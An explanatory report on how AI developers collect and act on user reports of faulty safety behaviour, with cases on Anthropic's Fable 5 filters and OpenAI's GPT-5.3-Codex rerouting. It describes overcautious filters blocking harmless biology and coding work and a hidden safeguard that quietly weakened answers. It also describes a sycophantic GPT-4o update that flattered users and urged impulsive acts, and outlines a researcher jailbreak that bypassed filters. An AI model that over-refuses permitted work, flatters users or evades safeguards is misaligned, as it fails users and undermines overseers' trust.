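# User reports of faulty safety behaviour in experimental AI releases: how developers collect them, act on them and what the reports can show

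## What an experimental release is and what a user can see of its safety failures

AI developers often release a new model to the public before they have finished adjusting its safeguards, and ask users to report what goes wrong. An experimental release is a model that a developer offers under a label such as "beta", "preview", "research preview" or "experimental", or with safeguards that the developer says it is still adjusting. A user report is any deliberate signal from a user about an answer, such as a thumbs-down click, a feedback command, a form, an appeal or an email. Developers hope to learn from these reports which harmful answers the system let through and which harmless requests it blocked.

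Users can learn little about a model's safety from its release label. Google, for instance, divides its Gemini models into stable, preview and experimental versions, and releases the experimental ones "to gather feedback". Its definitions cover billing, rate limits and how much notice customers get before Google withdraws a model, but not safeguards, so users cannot tell from the name whether an experimental model has a stricter or looser filter than usual. Developers whose software requests the "latest" version of a model may even get an experimental one without choosing it.

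### Why developers release first and adjust later

In 2019 OpenAI, the company that later built ChatGPT, initially held back GPT-2, a program that generates text, because it feared malicious use. In June 2020 it opened the successor, GPT-3, to outside developers through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send text to a model on OpenAI's own machines. OpenAI (2020) explained that it would start with a private beta because it could not foresee every consequence. Hosting the model let OpenAI narrow or end a customer's access if an application turned out to do harm, which nobody can do once a model is free to download. The company said it also wanted the revenue.

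OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews two years of deploying language models and claims insights that research alone could not have provided. Staff had paid particular attention to political influence campaigns, but they ended up stopping hundreds of actors who wanted GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Early on they had capped the length of generated texts, expecting propagandists to want long articles, but a pilot showed that the cap had little effect on violations. Academic benchmarks also often missed the risks that staff saw in practice. This is decent evidence that a developer learns from watching people use a model, but much weaker evidence for the value of user reports, because OpenAI detected the misuse itself and a spammer who gets the text he wants has no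 reason to report it.

Requests for user reports became prominent in the 2022 previews. OpenAI opened DALL·E 2, an image generator, to a limited group from April, and Jang (2022) wrote in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that the company had asked these users to flag problematic images. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that feedback from paid crowdworkers does not scale and may not reflect what ordinary users care about. Meta put their chatbot on a public website. ChatGPT followed in November as a free "research preview". OpenAI (2022) asked its users to report bad answers and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits for the best feedback.

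OpenAI now calls this approach iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* ties the approach to the view that each AI system is only somewhat more useful than the last, so experience with the current system is the way to make the next one safe. The GPT-2 decision reflected an older view that capability arrives in a jump, so it is prudent to treat even weak systems with outsized caution. The argument for learning from use also holds only if the mistakes along the way are tolerable. OpenAI partly concedes this by saying that some future model may be too risky for open release and may have to stay in controlled settings or with trusted users.

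Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that were deliberately overcautious. It planned to narrow them after launch, so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". How broad the filters are at launch largely determines which errors users see. When they are deliberately broad, users have requests wrongly blocked from the first day.

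### What can fail

A chatbot usually has more than one safeguard, and they can look alike to users. One is built into the model itself, which the developer trains to decline certain requests. A refusal is the model declining a request because of this training.

In much of this training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. These scores are called reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers combine several, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. If thousands of people click thumbs-up when a chatbot praises their holiday plans, and the developer feeds those clicks into training, praise earns a higher score and the model produces more of it. People cannot rate every answer, so developers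 also train a reward model on human ratings to predict how people would rate a new answer. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had trainers rank alternative answers to the same message and built its reward models from the rankings.

Training a model to be cautious can make it decline harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program on a laptop because the question mentions killing. OpenAI found a related problem in 2022, when training ChatGPT to be more careful about false statements also made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

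A safety filter is a separate automated classifier. It checks requests or answers and blocks or redirects those it judges dangerous. OpenAI kept the two safeguards apart when it launched ChatGPT, and asked for feedback on the model's problematic answers as well as on the errors of what it called the external content filter. A filter errs in two directions:

- A false positive is a harmless request or answer that the filter wrongly blocks, such as a parent's question about which cleaning products give off poisonous fumes when they mix.
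- A false negative is a harmful request or answer that the filter wrongly lets through, such as an order for a text message to swindle pensioners, worded as a homework exercise.

Some false positives are deliberate. A diagram in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) shows a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks so that it misses fewer harmful ones. A complaint about a block in that band can be accurate and still give the developer no new information. To make blocks less disruptive, a developer may use a fallback, which sends the blocked request to a less capable model instead of giving no answer. A student who asks how a virus enters a cell then still gets a reply, but from an older model. Professionals whose legitimate work is often blocked may get trusted access, meaning looser safeguards for users who have verified their identity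 or profession.

A model's general conduct can fail even when both of these safeguards work as designed. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. No single sentence of flattery looks like a dangerous request, so a filter for such requests doesn't catch it, and the user may enjoy the flattery.

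### The route of a report

A user notices a fault and reports it. Staff sort the report, someone reproduces the fault, and the developer chooses a remedy, tests it and releases it. The process can end at any of these steps, and many faults are never reported.

Whether users notice a safety failure depends heavily on what the developer shows them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a notice that announces the switch and a label on the answer that names the model. The user may still not know what caused the block, because files, search results and stored memories can also trigger the filter. Sometimes users get no notice. Fortune (2026) covered a Fable 5 safeguard that restricted some work on building advanced language models without telling the user. Anthropic said it affected roughly 0.03% of traffic, and later apologised and decided to make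 the safeguard visible. Until then, affected users could at most have complained of a strangely poor answer.

Users can report a fault with a click or a short message, but sorting the reports is harder because most systems receive a steady stream of complaints. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the DALL·E 2 images that people or software had flagged as possible violations, according to Jang, who did not say how many of the flags came from users. Reports of a real fault can also be hard to recognise at first. Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, but staff struggled to tell these reports from normal variation until late August, when they became frequent and persistent enough to stand out, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Those were infrastructure bugs, not safety failures, but safety complaints have to go through the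 same kind of sorting.

Someone must then reproduce the fault under observation. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, a programming tool, complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive. They were right, but they had no way to tell that the cause was a bug that kept deleting the model's record of its own reasoning. Anthropic struggled to reproduce the problem at first because an unrelated internal experiment got in the way and a change to the display suppressed the bug in most of the sessions where staff looked. The company also came to believe that the same bug had caused separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast.

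The available remedies differ greatly in speed.

- The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, can change within hours. OpenAI altered it late on a Sunday night to dampen GPT-4o's flattery, the same day that it concluded the update was misbehaving. Undoing such a change is just as simple.
- A filter threshold is the score above which the filter blocks. Moving it requires no training, so it should be about as quick and as easy to reverse. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes raising the sensitivity temporarily for users who repeatedly break the rules, then restoring it. A threshold only trades one error for the other, though: fewer false positives mean more false negatives.
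- A rollback puts an earlier version of the model back. OpenAI's took about 24 hours. It is reversible as long as the developer keeps both versions, but it brings back the old model's faults and discards whatever the new one did better.
- Filter retraining takes weeks. For the Fable 5 biology filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the filter should block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples from the rules and trained the filter again, over "several weeks". This can reduce both kinds of error at once, and the old filter remains available if the new one disappoints.
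- Model retraining is usually the slowest. Every GPT-4o update needed a new round of training that combined many separate adjustments, and OpenAI released five major ones in about a year. The developer can withdraw the whole update, but it cannot easily pull one bad lesson out of a trained model.

A thumbs-down therefore does not correct the model immediately. Even BlenderBot 3, which Meta built to learn from its users, was to learn in large batches, as Shuster and colleagues noted. All of these remedies work only while the developer still controls the model, so they cannot fix a copy that someone has already downloaded.

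Developers test remedies before release because quick fixes can cause new problems. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to a system prompt to curb a model's well-known wordiness. Broader tests afterwards showed a 3% drop in quality, and the company removed the line four days after adding it, The Decoder reported. Tests of a safety remedy have to check both that it catches harmful requests and that it lets harmless ones through. Anthropic checked that its retrained biology filter still caught harmful and ambiguous research requests while letting more harmless ones through. User reports can help with testing too. Biased images flagged by early DALL·E 2 users helped OpenAI both design and evaluate its fix. Before everyone receives the new version, developers may then run an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users and compares how the groups respond. Release can also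 be gradual. Anthropic's updated filter reached its own apps first and other companies' cloud platforms later.

### Who has reason to complain

The numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any filter for something rare. A chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
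|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 20,970 | 979,030 | 1,000,000 |

About 95% of the requests this filter blocks are harmless (19,980 of 20,970), even though it is accurate by most standards. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces many wrongful blocks. If one in a hundred of those blocks leads to a report, the developer receives about 200 complaints that the filter is too strict. Only ten harmful answers get through, and the people who received them may have wanted them.

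Some harmful answers are unwelcome to the people who receive them. If a chatbot insults someone or encourages a person in distress to hurt themselves, that person or a relative has good reason to report it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it was particularly interested in harmful answers that occurred in "non-adversarial conditions", meaning that the user was not trying to provoke them. Reports of false negatives are most plausible in these conditions, but the user still has to recognise the harm, and someone seeking medical advice may not be able to tell bad advice from good.

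If the developer loosened the invented filter so that it caught only 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 0.2% of harmless ones, it would miss 100 harmful requests instead of ten. Wrongful blocks would fall to 1,998, and at the same reporting rate, complaints about them would fall from about 200 to about 20. A developer who judged by complaints would see a tenfold improvement, but whether the looser filter is better depends on what the extra 90 harmful answers contain. They could be crude jokes, which would mean the old filter was absurdly strict, or working instructions for a weapon, which would make the new one reckless. The complaints would look the same in either case, and most would be requests for a looser filter.

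## What developers' documents and the law say about reporting channels

Anthropic and OpenAI each run several reporting channels, and the channel a user chooses determines what staff receive and whether the user can expect a reply. Both companies put rating buttons under answers in their chat apps. Users can type /feedback in the companies' programming tools, Claude Code and Codex. They can send longer complaints by email, through web forms or to support desks.

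According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users can report a harmful answer by clicking thumbs-down, tapping "Select an issue" and picking "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI also has a web form, *Report Content*, with fields for a link to the material, further details and whether the user believes it is illegal. The company says automated systems and trained staff review these reports. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* gives an email address for safety problems and asks for "enough detail for us to replicate the issue". Users can also write to that address about safeguards that get in their way. Anthropic has a separate form for universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably defeat the safeguards across many harmful requests. Some developers pay for such finds through bug bounties.

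Anthropic and OpenAI have separate channels for reporting wrongly blocked requests. When a filter moves a Claude user to a weaker model, Anthropic asks the user to choose "Send feedback" if the request had nothing to do with the restricted subjects, or if legitimate work keeps setting off the filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* makes a similar request. OpenAI added an "Over-refusal / safety check" option to Codex feedback on 16 February 2026, and its *Cyber Safety* asks users to send /feedback if OpenAI has wrongly rerouted their request to an older model.

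A block notice can point users to these channels when a filter blocks something by mistake. If the filter misses a harmful answer (a false negative), no notice appears, so a user who wants to report it has to find the right menu without help.

### Why users need to know that a filter acted

Suppose a toxicologist asks how a pesticide damages nerves, and a filter passes her question to a weaker model without telling her. She gets a thin answer, clicks thumbs-down and complains that the model is poor. Staff would probably look for a fault in the model rather than the filter. If she had seen a notice, she could have complained about the filter. Users affected by Fable 5's hidden safeguard were in the same position, and Anthropic later told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

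The meaning of a click also has to be clear. ChatGPT once displayed a policy warning with some answers and asked users to give the response a thumbs-down if the warning was mistaken. Someone who liked the answer had to rate it badly to object to the warning. A developer that trained on these clicks without separating them from other thumbs-downs would teach its model to avoid good answers. A separate reason code, like the one in Codex, removes the ambiguity.

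OpenAI displays a notice when some requests about cybersecurity or biology need an extra automated check. The answer may then arrive late, or the user may see "This content can't be shown". According to OpenAI, the check can be triggered by the content of a request or answer, or by a high volume of recent requests that its systems consider risky. In the second case, OpenAI may temporarily check everything the user asks certain GPT-5.6 models, including a question about a recipe. If the user reported that the recipe question was checked, the report would be accurate, but staff could not find the cause in that conversation. A thumbs-down doesn't immediately lift these account-wide checks. OpenAI first applied them in Codex and the API and has since extended them to ChatGPT, according to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

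Many people use a model through another company's product, and that company decides what they see. When a safety filter stops a request to Claude's API, the customer's software receives a normal response marked "refusal", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, even though the model itself didn't decline. The response usually names a category, such as cyber or biological harm, but Anthropic leaves this blank when no category fits. If the product's maker doesn't pass any of this on, users may see only an empty answer.

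API customers must set up fallback to a second model themselves. After a fallback handles a blocked request, Anthropic may send later messages in the conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. Those later answers lack the marker that records the handover, though software can tell from other fields which model replied. A user who notices ten messages later that the answers have got worse has little reason to connect this with the original block.

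### What a report carries and how long developers keep it

When someone rates a Claude answer on a consumer plan, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. The company removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, and may train models on the feedback. When a user deletes an ordinary conversation, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days. If the automated safety systems flag a conversation as a violation, Anthropic keeps it for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. A user who reports a mistaken flag with a thumbs-down may therefore extend the storage of that conversation from two years to five.

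If ChatGPT users who have opted out of training rate an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic does not train on business customers' conversations by default, except those they send as feedback. An organisation's owner can switch off the rating buttons, according to the business edition of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* OpenAI leaves feedback off in its API playground, a web page for trying out models, until an organisation's owner enables it. A thumbs-down there can share the conversation up to that point and any uploaded files with OpenAI, according to its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*.

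These terms probably discourage some of the people whose reports would be most useful. Security engineers whose work looks like an attack are more likely than most users to get false positives, and their conversations are full of their employers' code. In Claude Code, /feedback sends the full conversation history, including that code, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Anthropic also disables the command by default for customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms, so it receives fewer reports from them through this channel. It also offers a survey that records only a rating. Users who agree to a follow-up question can add a transcript, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months and may not use for training.

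According to OpenAI's *Codex Telemetry*, a Codex report contains a category and an optional note, and includes the session's recent logs only if the user opts in. Users of the Codex app can also open a public issue on the code-sharing site GitHub and quote the ID of the conversation they uploaded (OpenAI's *Troubleshooting* has a template). If a filter keeps blocking a harmless request, OpenAI Support asks for the exact safety message, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description with anything sensitive removed. Removing sensitive details protects confidential work, but staff may struggle to reproduce the fault if they can't use the request ID to find the original text.

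The table lists the main terms. "Not stated" means the developer's instructions for that channel don't cover the term, though a general privacy policy may still apply.

| Channel | What it carries | Use in training | Kept for | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude rating buttons | Whole conversation, styles and preferences | Possible | Up to 5 years | Not promised |
| Claude Code /feedback | Full history, including code | "Improve our products and services" | 5 years | Not promised |
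| Claude Code survey | Rating; transcript only with consent | Not allowed | Transcript up to 6 months | Not promised |
| Anthropic safety email | Whatever the user writes | Not stated | Not stated | Not promised |
| Anthropic ban appeal | Form linked to the account | Not stated | Not stated | Promised, no deadline |
| ChatGPT thumbs-down | Whole conversation, optional issue type | Possible, even after opting out | Not stated | Not promised |
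| Codex /feedback | Category, optional note, optional logs | Not stated | Not stated | Not promised |
| OpenAI Support | Safety message, request ID, description | Possible if the training setting is on | Not stated | No deadline |

OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* that it will, "as appropriate", tell people who report a violation whether their report led to enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to act against people who abuse the reporting process. For example, Anthropic may stop processing notices from someone who frequently sends plainly unfounded ones, after a warning.

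### Appeals against bans

A user who appeals an account ban is asking the developer to reverse a decision about one customer, while a user who reports an answer is asking it to fix a system that everyone uses. Either request can succeed without the other, because staff can restore an account without changing the filter that led to the ban, or improve the filter and leave the account closed.

According to Anthropic, a banned user logs in and fills out an appeal form, and a member of a suspended organisation can click "Request a review". Someone who has only had a warning writes to an email address instead. Anthropic promises to answer but warns that replies are taking longer than usual after a recent launch and a rise in email. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through Support and says it will reverse the action if an appeal succeeds. It may also temporarily limit an API customer's access to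 a model while it reviews suspicious cybersecurity activity, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. A customer who complained about this limit would be complaining about something other than a ban or a single blocked answer.

### Legal and platform duties

The law mostly concerns harmful or illegal output, and it gives users little help when a filter blocks a harmless question. China comes closest to imposing a general duty to hear complaints. Under Article 15 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, providers must offer a convenient way to complain, publish their procedure and response times (which they set themselves), handle complaints promptly and tell people the outcome. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the fault through measures such as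 further training of the model, and notify the authorities.

The Chinese measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they cover a public beta but not an internal prototype. A duty to act on complaints does not automatically improve safety. Article 4 of the measures forbids, among other things, incitement to overthrow the socialist system, so a complaint may well make a chatbot more guarded about politics.

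California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has a channel for the public that bypasses the developer. The state's Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for both developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". The law reserves this term for extreme events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
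- a catastrophic risk materialises, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage
- developers lose control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

A developer must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither a wrongly blocked biology question nor the flattery in the model update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 comes close to meeting these thresholds. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed.

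Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its deadline for a first report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, and is ten days for a death. Developers who sign the code also agree to help users report information about serious incidents by telling them about any direct reporting channels. A user's complaint can therefore lead to a report to the authorities, but only if the developer recognises that it describes a serious incident.

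Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a service that hosts other people's content to accept notices of illegal material, confirm receipt to senders who leave contact details and tell them what it decided. OpenAI has a form for these notices, according to its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Anthropic considers only some features of Claude.ai to fall under the Act, as it explains in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

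The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must meet the stricter rules that follow by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). OpenAI will have to assess systemic risks every year, and also before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on them. This would presumably apply even if OpenAI called the launch a preview. Vetted researchers will also gain access to data for studying systemic risks, and that data might one day include data on complaints.

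Since early 2024, Google Play, the Android app store, has required apps that generate content with AI to let users flag offensive material without leaving the app. Under the same rule, developers should use the flags to improve their filtering and moderation. The rule is a condition of offering an app in the store, not a law. The flags go to the app's developer, who may be using another company's model and has no duty under the rule to forward them to that company.

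### What the published figures cover

Developers' help pages are good evidence that a reporting channel exists and of what the company promises to do with a report, but not that the channel works. *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025) covered field research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which concluded that ChatGPT fell short of baseline expectations for reporting. An advocacy group has reason to look for faults, and OpenAI may have changed its menus since, but the company's own instructions are not enough to establish whether its reporting system is adequate.

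The most detailed numbers are for account bans. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. In the second half of 2024, it banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, according to its *Platform Security*. Appeals equalled just over 3% of bans in both periods, but the share that succeeded rose from about 4% to about 11%. This may be because Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or heard from a different mix of people. The figures also provide little information about the great majority of banned users, who never appealed. Some bans were unrelated to dangerous requests, since Anthropic also closes accounts opened from countries it doesn't serve.

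Neither company's main transparency page gives the number of user reports about individual answers, the time staff take to handle them or the share they uphold. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* has figures for government requests and child-safety reports, including 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, but none for user feedback. OpenAI does publish data on notices it receives under the DSA. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, it sorts them by the alleged violation and gives median handling times in hours, where "0 Hours" means half an hour or less. These notices allege that content broke the law or the rules, so they don't cover complaints that a filter blocked too much. The handling times also don't show whether the decisions were right or whether anyone changed the model.

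Anthropic's pricing gives an indirect clue about false positives. When a filter stops a request before any output, Anthropic charges for it if the filter was guarding against biological harm, the extraction of the model's reasoning or work on competing AI models, but not if it was a cybersecurity block. Anthropic's stated reason, as of September 2026, is that false positive rates are lowest in the categories it charges for. In its API documentation, however, it refers to low volumes of false positives, which is a different claim. If only 100 harmless requests a day touch on a restricted subject and the filter blocks 50 of them, the volume is low but the false positive rate is 50%. Anthropic gives no figure for either.

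## Case reports: filters that blocked too much

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model whose safeguards interfered with a good deal of harmless work. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. Both companies said at launch that the safeguards would affect some legitimate users while staff were still adjusting them. Anthropic has published far more about what it did next.

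### A wide margin at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, received Mythos 5. Everyone else got Fable 5 and its filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on these safeguards. It also made the safety margin much larger than at any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

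In cybersecurity, Anthropic wanted the filter to stop both clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for security holes, which defenders do as well as attackers. The margin covered requests beyond these. In biology, the company blocked almost everything, so a patient who wanted help reading a blood test could be switched to a weaker model. After such a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes back. The original request may then set off the filter again, because it is still in the conversation.

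pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic was promoting the model for drug discovery at the same launch. Goldman's (2026) *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* reports that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of his employer's product.

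Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Goldman on the day of the release that the company expected to block some harmless requests at first and was already working on improvements. Anthropic had therefore decided to narrow the filters before the public could complain about them. It narrowed one filter two months later. Complaints may have affected the timing or details of that change, but the change alone is not evidence that they did.

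### Protest over a hidden safeguard

The fiercest criticism at launch was of the safeguard that secretly weakened some answers about advanced AI development. Within hours of the release, critics learned of it from a paragraph in Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures.

Some critics objected to more than the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models for his work in such an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

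Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible but kept the restriction. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, still lists a narrow set of AI development tasks that trigger a fallback, including work on distributed training and the design of specialised chips. If the filter stops Lambert from working on one of these tasks, it is working as Anthropic intended. He could fairly complain about the rule, but retraining the filter would only make it enforce that rule more reliably. Staff who sort user reports therefore have to separate complaints about rules from reports of errors, which retraining can help with.

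Anthropic's spokesperson also warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined these filters to respond to new threats. Complaints could rise even if errors don't, because users can now see a block that Anthropic used to hide.

### The Amazon report

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after the release. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

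Anthropic then tested whether the technique had produced anything dangerous. Less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had bypassed the filter only within its safety margin, where the filter blocks routine defensive work as a precaution.

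This argument is reasonable, and outsiders with access to the Amazon report could check it because Anthropic named the models. But it covers only the vulnerabilities in that report. It matters more for safety whether the same prompts would have worked on harder vulnerabilities, where weaker models might not match Fable 5. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor. It says that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which supports its case, though this is Anthropic's own description of their view.

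The company trained a new filter to stop the technique anyway. According to Anthropic, the filter blocks the method in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, though in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

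The new filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic reports how well the filter stops one technique, but not how many more harmless requests it flags or how many programmers it interrupts. Someone fixing an ordinary bug was more likely to be wrongly blocked in July than in early June, because of a technique that Anthropic considered low-risk.

The Amazon report led to a stricter filter in less than three weeks. It came from skilled researchers, and others could reproduce their method, but the government's order had also taken the product offline, so the speed is weak evidence of how Anthropic usually treats a good report. The company has since announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit suspected cybersecurity jailbreaks. It is also drafting a shared severity scale for jailbreaks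 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### How Anthropic retrained the biology filter

On 7 August Anthropic announced a retrained version of the filter that let through many more harmless biology requests. Staff first revised the filter's "constitution", the rules for which content to block and which to allow, by describing harmless uses in detail so that the filter could make exceptions for them. For example, a rule against helping with toxins might need an exception for a nurse who asks about the symptoms of an overdose. After experts commented on the changes, staff produced new training data, retrained the filter and checked that it would still generally trigger on harmful requests and on dual-use research, meaning work that could help make a medicine or a weapon.

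The rules need this much care because dangerous and useful biology often involve the same steps. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that looked only for toxic substances would stop that research. If a filter accepted any medical purpose, people with bad intentions could easily get past it by describing their work as medicine.

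In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The company expects students, healthcare professionals and people with everyday health questions to benefit. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

An 85% fall in fallbacks does not mean that false positives fell by 85%, or that the filter still catches every risky request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old filter sent 1,000 biology requests a day to the weaker model, of which 100 were harmful or dual-use, and that the new filter sends 150, a fall of 85%. Those 150 could include all 100 risky requests and 50 harmless ones, which would be a very good result. They could also include 60 risky requests and 90 harmless ones, in which case 40 risky requests now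 get through each day.

Anthropic's final check should have caught the bad version, but the company has not said how many risky requests the new filter missed, and the word "generally" allows for some misses. The company cites government testing of its cybersecurity safeguards, but its biology announcement names no outside body that tested the filter. The evidence that users get fewer interruptions is therefore better than the evidence that the filter is as safe as before.

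Anthropic credits experts with commenting on the rules, but it does not say what role user reports played. It ends the announcement by inviting more feedback, and it says on its help page that reports of wrongly blocked requests help it narrow its safeguards. Reports could identify exceptions that the rules should make and supply test cases for the final check. But the original filter blocked almost all biology by design, so staff had little need for user reports to learn that it blocked questions about blood tests. Reports are probably more useful for the new filter, whose remaining mistakes are harder to predict.

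Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the successor model as a step towards addressing customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. That is a clearer acknowledgement of outside pressure, but such feedback could come from a hospital negotiating a contract or a student clicking thumbs-down.

### Rerouting that users found in their logs

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for models with dangerous abilities. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and added filters that monitored for suspicious activity and sent risky traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned on 5 February that these filters might affect developers and security professionals while the company calibrated them. Its example of an ambiguous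 request was "find vulnerabilities in my code", which someone might type to repair a program or to break into it.

On 12 February a subscriber to OpenAI's Pro plan had been working with the model since the morning when it became much slower and started to feel different. The subscriber switched on Codex's logs, found that GPT-5.2 had produced the answer, and posted the log on the discussion site Hacker News under *Ask HN* (2026). This is about as strong as user reports get, because it includes a time, a response ID and the model's name, which OpenAI could check against its own records. Few chatbot users would have managed to collect these details. Slowness alone would have been weak evidence, because a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* found the new model itself about three times slower than its predecessor and suspected heavy demand on launch day.

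At first, only the latest alpha version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed the notice for rerouted requests. OpenAI said all versions would have it within days. OpenAI added the separate feedback option for over-refusals and safety checks four days after the subscriber's log.

A software bug may have caused some of the rerouting. In a Hacker News thread that usefulposter opened, a commenter wrote that a bug had led OpenAI to wrongly flag some users for cyber abuse and that the company appeared to have fixed it. This account is secondhand, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* does not mention a bug. Staff would fix a bug by correcting the code, whereas a filter that misjudges requests needs a new threshold or new training. Users see the same weaker model in both cases, so they can't tell staff which repair is needed.

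OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", which could still mean serious trouble for a few people. Its checks worked largely at the account level, so a developer whose account was flagged in the morning for testing her own login page for weaknesses could still be getting the older model in the afternoon when she asked for help with a spreadsheet. With 100,000 users (again an invented number), a filter that did this to 100 of them would affect roughly 0.1% of traffic but could spoil nearly all the work of those 100.

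OpenAI said it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases. The developer would then get the older model for the login page and the newer one for the spreadsheet. Her report would also be more useful, because staff could look for the cause in the request she complained about. The advantage of account-level checks is that they can catch an attacker who splits a job into requests that each look harmless.

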